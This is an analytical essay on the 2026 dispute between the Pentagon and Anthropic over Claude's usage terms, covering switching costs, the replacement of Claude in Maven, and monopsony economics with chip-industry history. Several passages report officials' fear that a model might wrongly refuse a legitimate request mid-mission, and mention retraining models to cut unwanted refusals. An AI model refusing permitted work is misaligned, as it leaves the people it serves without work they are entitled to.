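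The signing doesn't seem to have earned Anthropic much goodwill either. When the company published its prospectus four weeks later, it was still fighting the Pentagon in court and still listed the return of export controls as a risk. Nor did OpenAI's contracts protect it from scrutiny. The Federal Trade Commission sent both companies formal demands for information about safety incidents and privacy, according to Infobae. The accord fits badly with the idea that a company must sell to the government to get a hearing, though it is only one event and Trump had his own reasons for wanting everyone included.

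### Political access without sales

The main objection is that most of these benefits are hard to measure, and companies that sell very little to governments seem able to get them too. Meta set up two political funds to back candidates friendly to AI, and one of them pledged tens of millions of dollars, according to Lau and colleagues. The consumer group Public Citizen, in *Generative Influence*, counted 3,570 people lobbying on AI in the United States in 2025. Only a handful of companies make frontier models, so most of those lobbyists must have worked for somebody else. The apparent hidden value of government contracts may simply be political access, which companies can get through donations, lobbying or their importance to the economy.

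Defenders of the hidden-value view can reply that access and sales are hard to separate in practice, because the same people often negotiate both at once. PYMNTS quoted Joseph Hoefer, chief AI officer at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, as saying that AI is an export-control question, an infrastructure project, a procurement relationship and a liability question "all at the same time". If one official handles all of these, a company that refuses the Pentagon's terms may have trouble getting a permit, even if nobody openly threatens it.

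Anthropic's lobbying record gives this some support. For the first quarter of 2026, it reported talking to lawmakers about AI procurement, Defense Department procurement, supply chain risk and "acceptable use policy", according to Axios. It also reported lobbying on export controls, energy and permitting, so it was raising its sales dispute and its wider policy aims in Congress in the same quarter. But the government cut Anthropic off that quarter, so the company would have had to raise procurement then whatever its usual practice was.

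OpenAI's lobbying record suggests the opposite. Its *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 lists AI, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and copyright, but not procurement. The next quarter's topics were much the same, with privacy added. In the third quarter of 2026 it lobbied Congress, the White House, the Commerce and State departments and the small-business agency, according to Infobae, whose list includes neither the Pentagon nor GSA. This isn't conclusive, because "cloud computing" could cover procurement, and the disclosure law applies to contacts with lawmakers and senior officials, so routine talks with a contracting officer wouldn't appear. Still, it looks as though OpenAI's lobbyists and sales staff mostly dealt with different people.

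The reply is stronger at the top of the government. Trump personally ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and seven months later he personally hosted the signing of the accord. When one person controls both purchases and policy, a developer can't be sure that a dispute over one won't affect the other. It may give way on a contract to protect a permit that no official has mentioned. The government would then get its terms because of what the developer fears, and there would be no record of this in lobbying forms or contract documents.

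## The case that governments depend on the developers

When a government stops buying from a developer, the developer loses revenue and perhaps more, but the government also loses the model. Some people think the government has more to lose, arguing that it has little bargaining power if it relies on a model it can't build for work it can't pause. The Pentagon officials who later banned Claude were among those most worried about this dependence.

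### The fear of a refusal during a mission

Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense who led the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic, traces his concern about relying on Claude to the US capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Anthropic afterwards asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid, a question Anthropic has called routine. Michael wondered what would happen if Claude refused a request during the next raid and left troops at risk, and he took the problem to Hegseth. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) quotes him saying on a podcast that it was "a whoa moment for the whole leadership", because the Pentagon had no other supplier to turn to.

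Officials also disliked having to ask permission. A senior official quoted by Axios said that Anthropic's two limits left a large gray area, and that the Pentagon couldn't negotiate each use with a supplier (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). In March the Pentagon said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". Amodei replied that the limits covered broad areas of use, not operational decisions (O'Brien and Toropin, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*, 2026).

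A developer could in theory interrupt a mission by switching the model off or altering it remotely, but this seems unlikely on a classified network. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov, the version for government users, once it was deployed. The appeals court that sided with the Pentagon in September still called the Pentagon's fear of interference reasonable, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates.

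A refusal by the model itself is more plausible. Developers train models to decline some requests, and a model may decline a legitimate one by mistake, without anyone at the company deciding it should. The court cited past refusals by Claude, although Anthropic had since resolved them. A new contract wouldn't remove this risk, because "any lawful use" language changes only what the military may ask for, and the model will keep refusing until the developer changes it. A commander who worries about refusals would still need a second model on the same network.

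Critics of outsourcing think the government would have a problem even if the developer cooperated fully. Chuck Flint, who runs the Coalition for Affordability and Prosperity, argued in *Anthropic dispute proves sovereign AI is next economic battleground* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that the federal government deploys AI systems it "does not fully control", so taxpayers fund "someone else's leverage". He wants agencies to control the data and infrastructure, and to settle the rules for access and disputes before they sign contracts.

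Flint also recommends a particular vendor, Cohere, so his article reads partly as a sales pitch. His remedy would solve only part of the problem. An agency that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to fear a remote shutdown, but it still can't build the next version or reliably tell from the model's internal numbers how the model will behave on a new task.

### Whether the government can play developers off against each other

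The opposing view is that several developers make models of about the same quality, so the government can do without any one of them. This claim is about substitutability, or how well and how fast a buyer can replace one supplier's product with another's. If it is high, a developer that refuses the government's terms loses the work to a rival.

The Pentagon tried to use this competition. In February 2026 it was negotiating with OpenAI, Google and xAI during its dispute with Anthropic, Axios reported. The senior official claimed that one of the three had already accepted use for all lawful purposes and that the others were more flexible than Anthropic. Michael then brought in OpenAI and xAI for classified work and pursued Google. He said he wanted to give them all "the same exact terms because I need redundancy".

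Lockheed Martin seemed to be in the position that Michael wanted. When the ban reached defense contractors, the company said it expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on a single model vendor for any portion of its work. But Lockheed had reason to reassure the Pentagon and its shareholders, and it could presumably do much of its work on ordinary company networks, where it could choose among commercial models.

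The Pentagon had less choice on its classified networks. It had two large language models there in February, of which only Claude was a frontier model, according to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026). The senior official who praised the rivals' flexibility also admitted they were "just behind" in specialized government applications.

Competition helps the government only if at least one good rival accepts its terms. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on Anthropic's two limits, the Pentagon would have faced those limits whichever of the four it bought from.

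### The cost of replacing a model

It helps to split the switching cost into a one-time expense and a loss that continues for a while:

switching cost = F + g × T

- F is the one-time cost of approving the new model, rebuilding software around it and retraining staff.
- g is the value lost each month because the new model is worse than the old one.
- T is the number of months until the new model catches up.

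Suppose, with invented numbers, that F is $300 million, g is $20 million and T is three months. Switching costs $360 million. If the government has already spent $250 million of that preparing a second model, switching costs only another $110 million. The government can then carry out a threat to leave at a much lower additional cost, although its total spending is the same.

The first part of F is accreditation, the security approval a model needs before it can run on a classified network. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to get it, in late 2024. A defense official told Defense One that Anthropic's tools were the easiest to deploy on Amazon's cloud, which supplies the largest part of the Pentagon's main cloud contract. Google ran Gemini on its own cloud, xAI had partnered with Oracle, and OpenAI worked mainly with Microsoft.

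Estimates of how long a replacement would take varied widely. Defense One's sources said it would take three months or longer to get a comparable tool back on classified networks, and possibly more than a year to replace the capability. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a new system to replace an existing one could take 12 to 18 months, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Much of this has to be done only once for each developer, so after ChatGPT and Grok are approved, the Pentagon should be able to move work between them without repeating the whole process.

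Integration into other software comes next, and it mattered most in Maven. Maven puts data from many sources on one map, where an officer can select a target, compare the weapons available and order a strike. US Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the think tank CSIS. The language model lets users ask questions in plain English and can look for patterns across thousands of detections made by other AI systems.

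Palantir says its software works with many models, and a source close to the company told Scientific American that it is "simple to swap out the models" (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). But Palantir had built prompts and workflows in Maven with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and would have to rebuild parts of the software, according to Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026). Both accounts can be true, because Palantir may need only minutes to connect another model but much longer to fix everything it designed around Claude.

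Other contractors had to find out where they used Claude before they could remove it. In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by August 1 and remove them by September 1. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) pointed out that this could be hard, because software companies often build on each other's products. A contractor might depend on Claude through a supplier without knowing it.

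Prompts and agents also make switching models harder, because instructions that suit one model may not suit another. Suppose an analyst's prompt makes Claude list vehicle sightings in a fixed format for another program to read. If the new model adds an opening sentence, the program may fail, and someone has to rewrite the prompt. An agent, a model set up to carry out a series of steps by itself, can contain many such instructions. Air Force Times reported that Pentagon developers were frustrated at losing the agents they had built to sift through data. Ordinary code that Claude wrote is easier to keep, since it can run without Claude.

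The military also has to evaluate the replacement. Defense One's sources said operators would have to change the data they feed into it and check that it works as they expect. They would also have to reconsider how they share data with intelligence agencies, which used Claude widely. But a careful user would have to do some of this testing even without changing developers, because a new version of Claude can behave differently from the old one.

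The loss of staff habits is harder to measure in dollars. People who use a model every day learn which answers to distrust. Scientific American reported that Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, worries that after a switch users will look for Claude's mistakes and miss the new model's. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. An IT contractor told reporters that career staff hated the order because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI".

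The term g × T covers any ability that the replacement lacks. CSIS reports that an official at the agency that analyzes satellite imagery said language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. The fivefold gain measures the value of having a language model at all. If ChatGPT provides most of the same speed, the Pentagon loses only the difference in speed between the two models by giving up Claude.

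Anthropic's newer Mythos model may be a better example of a model that is hard to replace. In May, Michael called it "a separate national security moment" because it can find and patch software vulnerabilities, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which reposts his later remarks on CNBC. He said the government as a whole was handling it, separately from the Pentagon's dispute. Officials who wanted to stop using Claude to analyze intelligence might still have wanted Mythos to defend networks.

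### How the Pentagon removed Claude

The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Hegseth announced the ban. The military kept using Claude, mainly to sift and summarize intelligence reports, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It's Deemed a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites people familiar with the operations who said Claude had become central to them. On the day the Pentagon formalized the designation, a source confirmed to Reuters that the military was still using Claude (*Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Kahn said, however, that Claude had no connection to systems that could launch a weapon.

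The six-month phase-out kept the Pentagon from going without a frontier model on its classified networks, which would have been far worse than using a slightly weaker one. But the phase-out required Anthropic's cooperation. If dependence gave Anthropic power over the Pentagon, the time to use it was the start of a war, when Anthropic could have threatened to withdraw Claude at once. Amodei instead said he wanted to make sure that troops kept important tools during major combat.

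He may have thought a sudden withdrawal would be wrong. Anthropic also had reason to fear the Defense Production Act, an emergency law under which officials had threatened to take its product without permission. Whatever the reason, Anthropic did not use the Pentagon's dependence as a threat. It got a gradual exit, but the Pentagon did not accept its limits.

The Pentagon allowed for some use of Anthropic's products beyond the six-month ramp-down. In a March 6 memo, its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, offered exemptions in "rare and extraordinary circumstances", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). The activity had to be critical to national security and have no viable alternative. CBS News reported that only Davies could approve an exemption and that the unit had to submit a plan for managing the risk.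 It is unclear whether she granted any.

The deadline also slipped twice. Hegseth's six months would have ended on August 27. Breaking Defense found that Davies' March memo gave units 180 days, until September 2, and that an almost identical memo in April restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to September 29. Some of the delay had little to do with technology. The Air Force took until May 21 to issue its own order, which was less than a page long.

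Some staff were also in no hurry to make the change. A Pentagon technologist told reporters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" it because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of another federal agency planned to delay, hoping the two sides would settle. Others moved quickly. On March 20, a Marine Corps colonel said that the Marines would not use Claude within Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, 2026, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*).

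In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). Michael told reporters that by September 10 it had switched about 90% of its classified AI work to other models, and that Palantir's Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

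On October 5 a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", and MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports the same statement from a spokesperson. But the BBC's sources said staff had still been using Claude the week before, for intelligence work and operations against Iran. One said Pentagon employees had used Anthropic's tools, including Mythos, throughout the dispute.

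These accounts seem to conflict with Michael's claim about Maven, since several of the BBC's sources said staff had used Claude through it. Those sources may have been describing the months before the switch, and the use in late September may have taken place outside Maven. Michael also had a reason to make the removal look quick and complete.

His latest public answer was narrower than the October statement. Asked on November 20 whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said "not for sort of war activities", and not for supply chain work or the uses that Anthropic refuses, according to Freedom Bunker. That doesn't rule out other uses, perhaps including Mythos for network defense, but he didn't say there were any.

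If the October statement is right, the removal took a little over seven months from Hegseth's announcement. That is longer than he ordered but shorter than Saunders estimated, even with a war, a slow bureaucracy and reluctant staff. So switching costs delayed the Pentagon but did not lock it in, meaning they did not keep it with a supplier it would otherwise have left.

The Pentagon might have come closer to lock-in if it had waited. Palantir claims that the number of Maven users has doubled every six months, and CSIS used this to estimate growth from 20,000 users in May 2025 to roughly 80,000. If each user adds to the cost of retraining, that part of F was growing fourfold a year. This suggests another reason the government went ahead despite the disruption. A buyer that discovers it is becoming dependent may prefer an expensive break now to a more expensive one later.

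### How long a lead lasts

Claude's users in early 2026 generally thought it was better than its rivals. One contractor called it "the best" and complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question, according to Air Force Times. Pentagon officials also praised Claude's capabilities while threatening Anthropic, as Axios reported in *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026).

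By September, Michael was saying that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. This is weak evidence about the models, because he was defending his own decision. If Maven had stopped using Claude months earlier, its users were also comparing a new ChatGPT with an old Claude. But his account suggests that OpenAI's model had become good enough for the work, which matters more for the government's leverage than which model is best.

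Michael also said that the leading developer changes every month, or "maybe every week". That may be an exaggeration, but if leads are anywhere near that short, T is small and a buyer loses little by moving to a rival that is slightly behind. The models available on classified networks change much more slowly. Claude was the only frontier model on them for more than a year, while its rivals released new models. Accreditation therefore seems to have protected Anthropic's position for longer than Claude's quality alone would have.

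The software around a model can matter more than the model. A US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official didn't blame the government's choice of models. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal, had no way for other software to call a model, and users couldn't build agents or use it inside their email. Replacing the chatbot on such a system is fairly easy because users have built so little around it. If the Pentagon adds the missing features, its staff will get more done but will find it harder to change models.

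### What keeps a supplier replaceable

Having several suppliers under contract helps only if more than one can do the work at short notice. A backup model needs approval on the right network, recent testing and some staff who know how to use it. Michael has promised that the Pentagon will never again be "single-threaded" with one model. Keeping several ready makes it easier to leave any one developer, but it costs money and spreads the Pentagon's spending more thinly, so each developer has less revenue to lose by refusing a demand.

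Excluding Anthropic also leaves the Pentagon with one fewer supplier to turn to if OpenAI or Google later refuses a request. It can still bargain with the remaining suppliers, but they know that Claude is no longer an easy fallback.

Portable interfaces make it easier to switch suppliers. A program sends its requests in a standard form, and an administrator can change which model receives them. Palantir offers something like this to commercial customers, who can choose from a catalog of models. However, a standard connection doesn't make models behave alike, so an agency still has to test its prompts and agents when it switches. Running a second model on a sample of real tasks and comparing the results can make that testing easier.

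Open-weight models are another fallback. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so an agency can run a copy on its own computers that no supplier can take away. The agency can also retrain the model to reduce unwanted refusals. But it has to approve, secure and maintain the model itself, and it may wait a long time for a better version. An open-weight model also helps in a negotiation only if it is good enough for the task. The Pentagon already had a second, weaker language model on its classified networks in February, yet Michael spoke as though it had no alternative to Claude.

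Data rights determine how much an agency can take with it when it changes developers. If it owns its prompts, test questions and records of past answers, it can run the same tasks on a new model and compare the results. If a contractor owns them, the agency may have to pay for them again or start over. These rights are much easier to negotiate before staff have built years of work around one product.

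Developers can make themselves harder to replace. Michael said that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" partly because its rivals had been slower to send engineers to work alongside customers. These engineers solve problems that a general product doesn't, and their solutions may work only with their employer's model. Low introductory prices can have a similar effect if staff build on a product before the agency has to pay full price.

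An agency that no longer depends on a developer can still depend on the contractor that connects it to the models. While the Pentagon was replacing Claude inside Maven, it made a longer commitment to Maven itself. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that the platform become a formal program with its own place in the budget. The Pentagon then requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system for fiscal 2027, according to CSIS. It may now find the model inside Maven easier to replace than Palantir, the contractor.

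## Whether defense buyers still have monopsony power

If the Pentagon turns down a fighter jet, the manufacturer can't sell it to commercial customers instead. The common belief in government buying power comes largely from markets like this, where a supplier must accept the Pentagon's terms or leave the market. Economists call a market a monopsony when it has only one buyer, or one buyer large enough to move the price and terms. *Antitrust Policy and Monopsony* (Blair and Harrison, 1991) treats monopsony as the mirror image of monopoly. A monopsonist lowers the price it pays by buying less, just as a monopolist raises its price by selling less.

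The Pentagon and NASA once had monopsony power over computer chips. Whether the Pentagon has it over frontier models depends partly on its share of purchases.

### How market share limits a buyer's power

When the only buyer in a market cuts its purchases, sellers have to lower their price or make less. When a small buyer does the same, other customers take what it leaves and the price hardly moves. Three quantities determine how large the effect is:

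- s is the government's share of total output.
- e is the elasticity of total supply, the percentage by which output rises when the price rises 1%.
- d is the size of other buyers' demand elasticity, the percentage by which their purchases fall when the price rises 1%.

Suppose the government offers 1% more. Sellers raise total output by e percent, and other buyers cut their purchases by d percent, which frees more output for the government. Total output is 1/s times what the government buys, and other buyers' purchases are (1−s)/s times what it buys. As a percentage of its own purchases, the extra amount the government can get is therefore

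e/s + ((1−s)/s) × d

If the elasticity of supply facing the government is low, the government has to raise its price a lot to get a little more, and it pays that higher price on everything it buys. A buyer seeking the best deal for itself therefore stops buying while the last unit is still worth more than its price. The gap between value and price, as a fraction of the price, is at most one divided by the elasticity. *Monopsony in American Labor Markets* gives the same rule for an employer, where the gap is between what the last worker produces and the wage.

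Suppose the elasticities of market supply (e) and of other buyers' demand (d) are both 1. If the government buys all the output, the supply elasticity it faces is 1 and the gap between the last unit's value and its price is 100% of the price, so it pays $100 for a unit worth $200. If it buys 1% of output, the elasticity is 100 + 99 = 199 and the gap is about 0.5%, so it pays $199 for the same unit. Government contracts contribute at most roughly 1% of Anthropic's revenue.

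The gap shrinks further if other customers respond more strongly to price. With d = 5, a buyer with a 1% share faces an elasticity of 595, and the gap is less than 0.2%. Frontier developers, which are short of computing capacity, are probably closer to this case.

### Why frontier AI is closer to a negotiation

The textbook account of monopsony assumes that sellers have no power over the price. That fits farmers selling sugar beets to a single refinery, but only a few companies make frontier models, and they set their own prices. The government also mostly wants different usage terms, and buying less of a model doesn't change those.

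*Buyer Power*, a survey of the economics, distinguishes monopsony over powerless suppliers from the power a large buyer may have against large suppliers, and finds that the two affect competition quite differently. In *Welfare Effects of Buyer and Seller Power*, Demirer and Rubens (2025) model a market that either side can distort. Which side does so depends mainly on how sellers' supply and final customers' demand respond to price, so the number of buyers alone doesn't determine which side has more power.

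With few sellers and one large buyer, it makes more sense to ask what each side could get elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is worth $100 million a year to an agency and costs the developer $20 million to provide. Any price between those would benefit both. But a rival offers an equally good model for $40 million, so the agency won't pay more than that. A private customer offers the developer $35 million for the same computing capacity, so the developer won't accept less. They will settle between $35 million and $40 million, whatever share of the developer's revenue comes from the government.

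Now suppose the agency asks for a usage term that would cost the developer $10 million in lost staff and customers, which raises the developer's minimum price to $45 million. If the rival accepts the term at $40 million, the developer loses the sale. If the rival refuses too, the agency has to pay more or drop the term.

### Integrated circuits

The integrated circuit, a chip that combines many transistors, is the best-known case of a government market turning into a commercial one. *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery, 2011) gives the government's share of US sales from 1962. The last two columns below are calculated from his figures, and the final one uses the formula with e = d = 1.

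| Year | US sales ($ million) | Government share | Government purchases ($ million) | Greatest gap between value and price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 100% | 4 | 100% |
| 1965 | 79 | 55% | 43 | 38% |
| 1969 | 413 | 36% | 149 | 22% |
| 1974 | 1,204 | 20% | 241 | 11% |
| 1978 | 2,080 | 10% | 208 | 5% |

The early figures are uncertain. The website History of Computer Communications puts the government's share at 72% in 1965, 53% in 1966 and 43% in 1967. Either way, other buyers had overtaken the government by 1969, eight years after the chips went on sale. The government bought about fifty times as much in 1978 as in 1962, but its share fell by nine-tenths because everyone else's purchases grew much faster.

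The first buyers were mainly the Apollo moon program and the Air Force's Minuteman II missile. Fairchild, a major supplier, shipped about 100,000 devices for Apollo in 1964 alone, according to FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018). A chip that cost $32 in 1961 cost $1.25 ten years later. The economist John Tilton, whose 1971 study Mowery draws on, found that each doubling of cumulative output cut production costs by 20 to 30%. The government therefore drove the price down by buying more, whereas a textbook monopsonist does so by buying less. Chips also became cheap enough for other buyers, which ended the government's dominance of the market.

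When the military dominated the chip market, it obtained a concession that no software company would now consider. If it designed a system around one company's chip, it required that company to develop a "second source", another American manufacturer that could make an identical part. Firms complied by giving competitors their designs and enough know-how to copy the product. A modern equivalent would be the Pentagon making OpenAI give Google everything needed to reproduce ChatGPT. In 2026 the Pentagon had to buy several different models for redundancy.

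Government purchasing also influenced what companies chose to develop. Texas Instruments invented the integrated circuit with little military funding, but Mowery thinks the prospect of large orders led the company to spend its own money. The government sometimes had this influence without being the main customer. When IBM was deciding whether to mass-produce its 650 computer in the 1950s, it forecast sales of 250 machines, 50 of them to federal agencies. The expected federal sales influenced its decision to go ahead, and it eventually sold 1,800 machines.

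By 1980, military chips could survive heat and vibration but were often less capable than the commercial chips made by the Pentagon's own suppliers. The Pentagon started a program to develop very fast military chips, which was planned to take six years and cost slightly more than $200 million. It took ten years, cost nearly $900 million and failed to meet its objectives. Mowery attributes the failure to the government's limited influence in a market that commercial products by then dominated.

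The government was never the main customer for frontier AI, even early on. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users before the Pentagon signed its first large agreements with frontier developers in 2025. The Pentagon therefore started in roughly the position it had reached as a chip buyer by the late 1970s, accounting for a small share of a fast-growing market and buying products that companies had designed for other customers.

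### The turn to commercial buying

Defense money also became less important to research. Tilton estimates that federal funds paid for nearly a quarter of the semiconductor industry's research in the late 1950s. In computing, federal funds paid for 59% of research at seven companies, including IBM and General Electric, from 1949 to 1959, and about 13% of research in the office and computing machinery industry by 1981. The comparison is rough because the two computing figures cover different groups of companies. According to a U.S. Senate hearing record from the late 1970s, federal research spending had dropped more than 16% in real terms in a decade, largely because of cuts to defense and space.

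Government funding for defense research can still increase private research spending. Dubach's *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* cites a 2025 economics paper which found that a 10% rise in government-funded defense research leads to a 5 to 6% rise in private research in the same industry. But government research funding is a small share of the money available to a frontier developer that raises tens of billions of dollars from investors.

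In 1994 the US government largely accepted that it would have to buy what the commercial market made. William Perry, then defense secretary, told the military to stop using its own detailed specifications where commercial ones would do. A federal law passed that year established a general preference for buying commercial products. Under the rules that followed, an agency normally buys commercial software with the license the supplier offers to the public, if it is consistent with federal law and meets the agency's needs.

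This arrangement let the Pentagon share development costs with millions of other customers. In return, it gave up much of its say over how suppliers designed their products. The "any lawful use" demand partly reverses that bargain, because the Pentagon wants the commercial product without the commercial usage policy. The exception for an agency's needs gives the Pentagon an argument for this demand, but the supplier can still decline to sell.

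### From 51 contractors to five

The Pentagon remained the main buyer of weapons but lost most of its sellers. Dubach describes a 1993 dinner that one guest named the Last Supper. At the dinner, Perry and his boss, Les Aspin, told the heads of defense companies that most of their firms would not survive the cuts that followed the Cold War, and that the government would not stop them from merging.

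The Defense Department counted 51 aerospace and defense prime contractors in 1990 and five in 2015: Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing (Clifford Chance's *Department of Defense Releases Report on State of Competition* (2022)). The number of companies making tactical missiles fell from 13 to three, according to Defense Daily. The department also reported that 58.3% of its contract dollars were awarded competitively in fiscal 2014 and 52% in 2021. More than 90% of contract actions were competitive, so the contracts awarded without competition must have been mostly large ones.

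The U.S. Air Force's *DOD Report* describes a concern that having fewer suppliers meant less pressure to innovate and lower prices. Clifford Chance also points out that when a weapon needs an upgrade, the Pentagon may have to buy the upgrade from the company that built the weapon, and it can't easily threaten to go elsewhere.

The Pentagon's approach to missile makers in 2026 shows how a dominant buyer behaves when it has few suppliers. According to the Pentagon's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), it has negotiated long-term agreements that promise steady orders to get lower unit prices and new factories. A textbook monopsonist would get a lower price by buying less, but the Pentagon promises to buy more because the missile makers won't expand without a commitment.

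Frontier AI has about as few leading sellers as the missile market, but AI developers have thousands of customers besides the Pentagon. The Pentagon therefore has similarly few alternatives when it buys AI, and it lacks the leverage of being the only buyer.

### Lockheed Martin, frontier developers and SpaceX

Lockheed Martin and the Pentagon have strong leverage over each other. Lockheed gets nearly three-quarters of its revenue from the US government, according to its annual report, and can't afford to lose that business. Dubach puts the F-35 fighter alone at 26% of Lockheed's sales. But the Pentagon can't buy an F-35 from anyone else, and switching to another aircraft would take many years. The two argue constantly about cost and delivery dates, but neither can credibly threaten to leave.

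The Pentagon and an independent frontier developer depend on each other much less than the Pentagon and a fighter manufacturer do. The developer loses little revenue if the Pentagon leaves, and the Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude, far less than it would need to replace a fighter jet. Because either side can tolerate a split, a dispute over terms is much more likely to cause one, which is roughly what happened with Anthropic.

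SpaceX has a large commercial business, and it also sells launches and spacecraft that the government can't quickly get elsewhere. In June 2025, during a public quarrel with Elon Musk, President Trump suggested canceling the government contracts of Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would start decommissioning Dragon, the capsule NASA used to take astronauts to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat within hours, and the government went on buying from SpaceX. Carrying out either threat would have badly hurt the side that made it.

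This mutual dependence partly protects Grok. The government could stop using the model without losing access to rockets, and SpaceX would be foolish to risk its launch business over Grok's usage policy. But an official who wanted to punish SpaceX for refusing a demand about Grok would have to avoid disrupting launches, which rules out many of the most damaging threats.

Dubach expects frontier developers to become more like Lockheed, depending more and more on the government once they have built secure facilities and hired staff with clearances. His main example, Palantir, only partly supports this. Palantir built its business around government work, but the government's share of its revenue fell from 58.2% in 2021 to 53.7% in 2025 because its commercial business grew faster.

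### Where the Pentagon is still the only buyer

People who think defense buyers still have real power can point out that "AI" is too broad a market. A private company can't lawfully buy a system for choosing bombing targets or many of the tools for breaking into foreign networks. The only customers for these products are the US government and the foreign governments it allows to buy them. If s is close to 1 in those markets, a supplier's commercial sales of other products don't help it find another buyer for these.

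A buyer can use its power in one market to get concessions in another. Blair and Harrison describe a 1948 Supreme Court case about a chain that owned the only movie theater in some towns and had competitors in others. The chain would show distributors' films in the first group of towns only if they gave it exclusive rights in the second. The Pentagon could try something similar by making classified work conditional on the terms a developer accepts for ordinary office use.

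The theater chain's demand worked because distributors badly wanted to reach the towns with only one theater. A frontier developer, by contrast, can ignore the market for targeting systems and still sell its general model to everyone else. The Pentagon has more power as the only buyer over a company like Palantir, which builds the military system around the model. The Pentagon can demand that such a company use only models with acceptable terms, although it has also come to rely heavily on Palantir.

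Allies may add to American buying power. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025, and militaries that want to fight alongside US forces have good reason to buy compatible systems. If they copied the Pentagon's contract terms, a developer that refused those terms would lose all of their business at once. But even if allied purchases doubled the defense share of a developer's output from 1% to 2%, the gap in the formula would rise only from about 0.5% to 1%. With a 5% share, the gap would still be under 3%. Common terms among allies matter more for the business a developer would lose by refusing than for the price it can charge.

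The government can also pay new companies to compete with established ones, as it did in chips. The US military gave large orders to firms with little or no history of supplying it, while European defense ministries mostly funded established suppliers. By 1959, new firms made 63% of American semiconductor sales. Congress is trying this again with weapons, and the Senate's spending bill for fiscal 2027 includes $1.9 billion for missiles and other munitions from new entrants, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*.

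Defense buyers can bring in new suppliers much more easily for drones and software than for frontier models. MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon requested $956 million for the Defense Innovation Unit, its main office for buying from technology companies. Anthropic pays SpaceX more than that every month for computing capacity. A new company with a few hundred million dollars could adapt an open-weight model for military work, which might be good enough for many tasks, but it could not train a rival to the best commercial models.

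### Whether defense's share is growing

Pentagon budget requests for AI have risen quickly. Dubach compares $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal 2025 with a request of $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, and calls this a sevenfold increase. The second figure covers more kinds of spending, including drones, so the increase for AI alone is probably smaller.

The request for fiscal 2027 is larger still. It includes $102.5 billion for drones and AI. Of that, $53.6 billion would go to drones and $46 billion to what the Pentagon calls sovereign AI infrastructure, meaning computing centers that the government mostly owns. Another $2.4 billion would go to a classified program called AI-enabled deterrence, and $500 million to projects meant to speed up the military's use of AI. The Pentagon's total research and development request rose by about 45%, from $144.9 billion to $210.4 billion,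 according to GovCIO Media's *FY27 Budget Maps Out Plans for Federal IT Modernization*.

Most of this money would not go to frontier developers. The drone money would buy aircraft, defenses against enemy drones, logistics and training. Much of the infrastructure money would presumably go to companies that build data centers and make chips. If a tenth of the $46 billion went to developers in a single year, they would share $4.6 billion. That is less than 7% of the annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026 of Anthropic, the only independent developer with published accounts.

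The infrastructure could still strengthen the Pentagon's position by letting it run open-weight models at scale in its own computing centers and depend less on the developers' cloud partners. The plan includes a "strategic training core", which suggests that the Pentagon also wants to train or adapt models. But $46 billion spread over several years is less than the $69.8 billion Anthropic has committed to pay, mostly for computing, within twelve months. The government would have a useful fallback, though its models would probably be noticeably less capable than the leading commercial ones.

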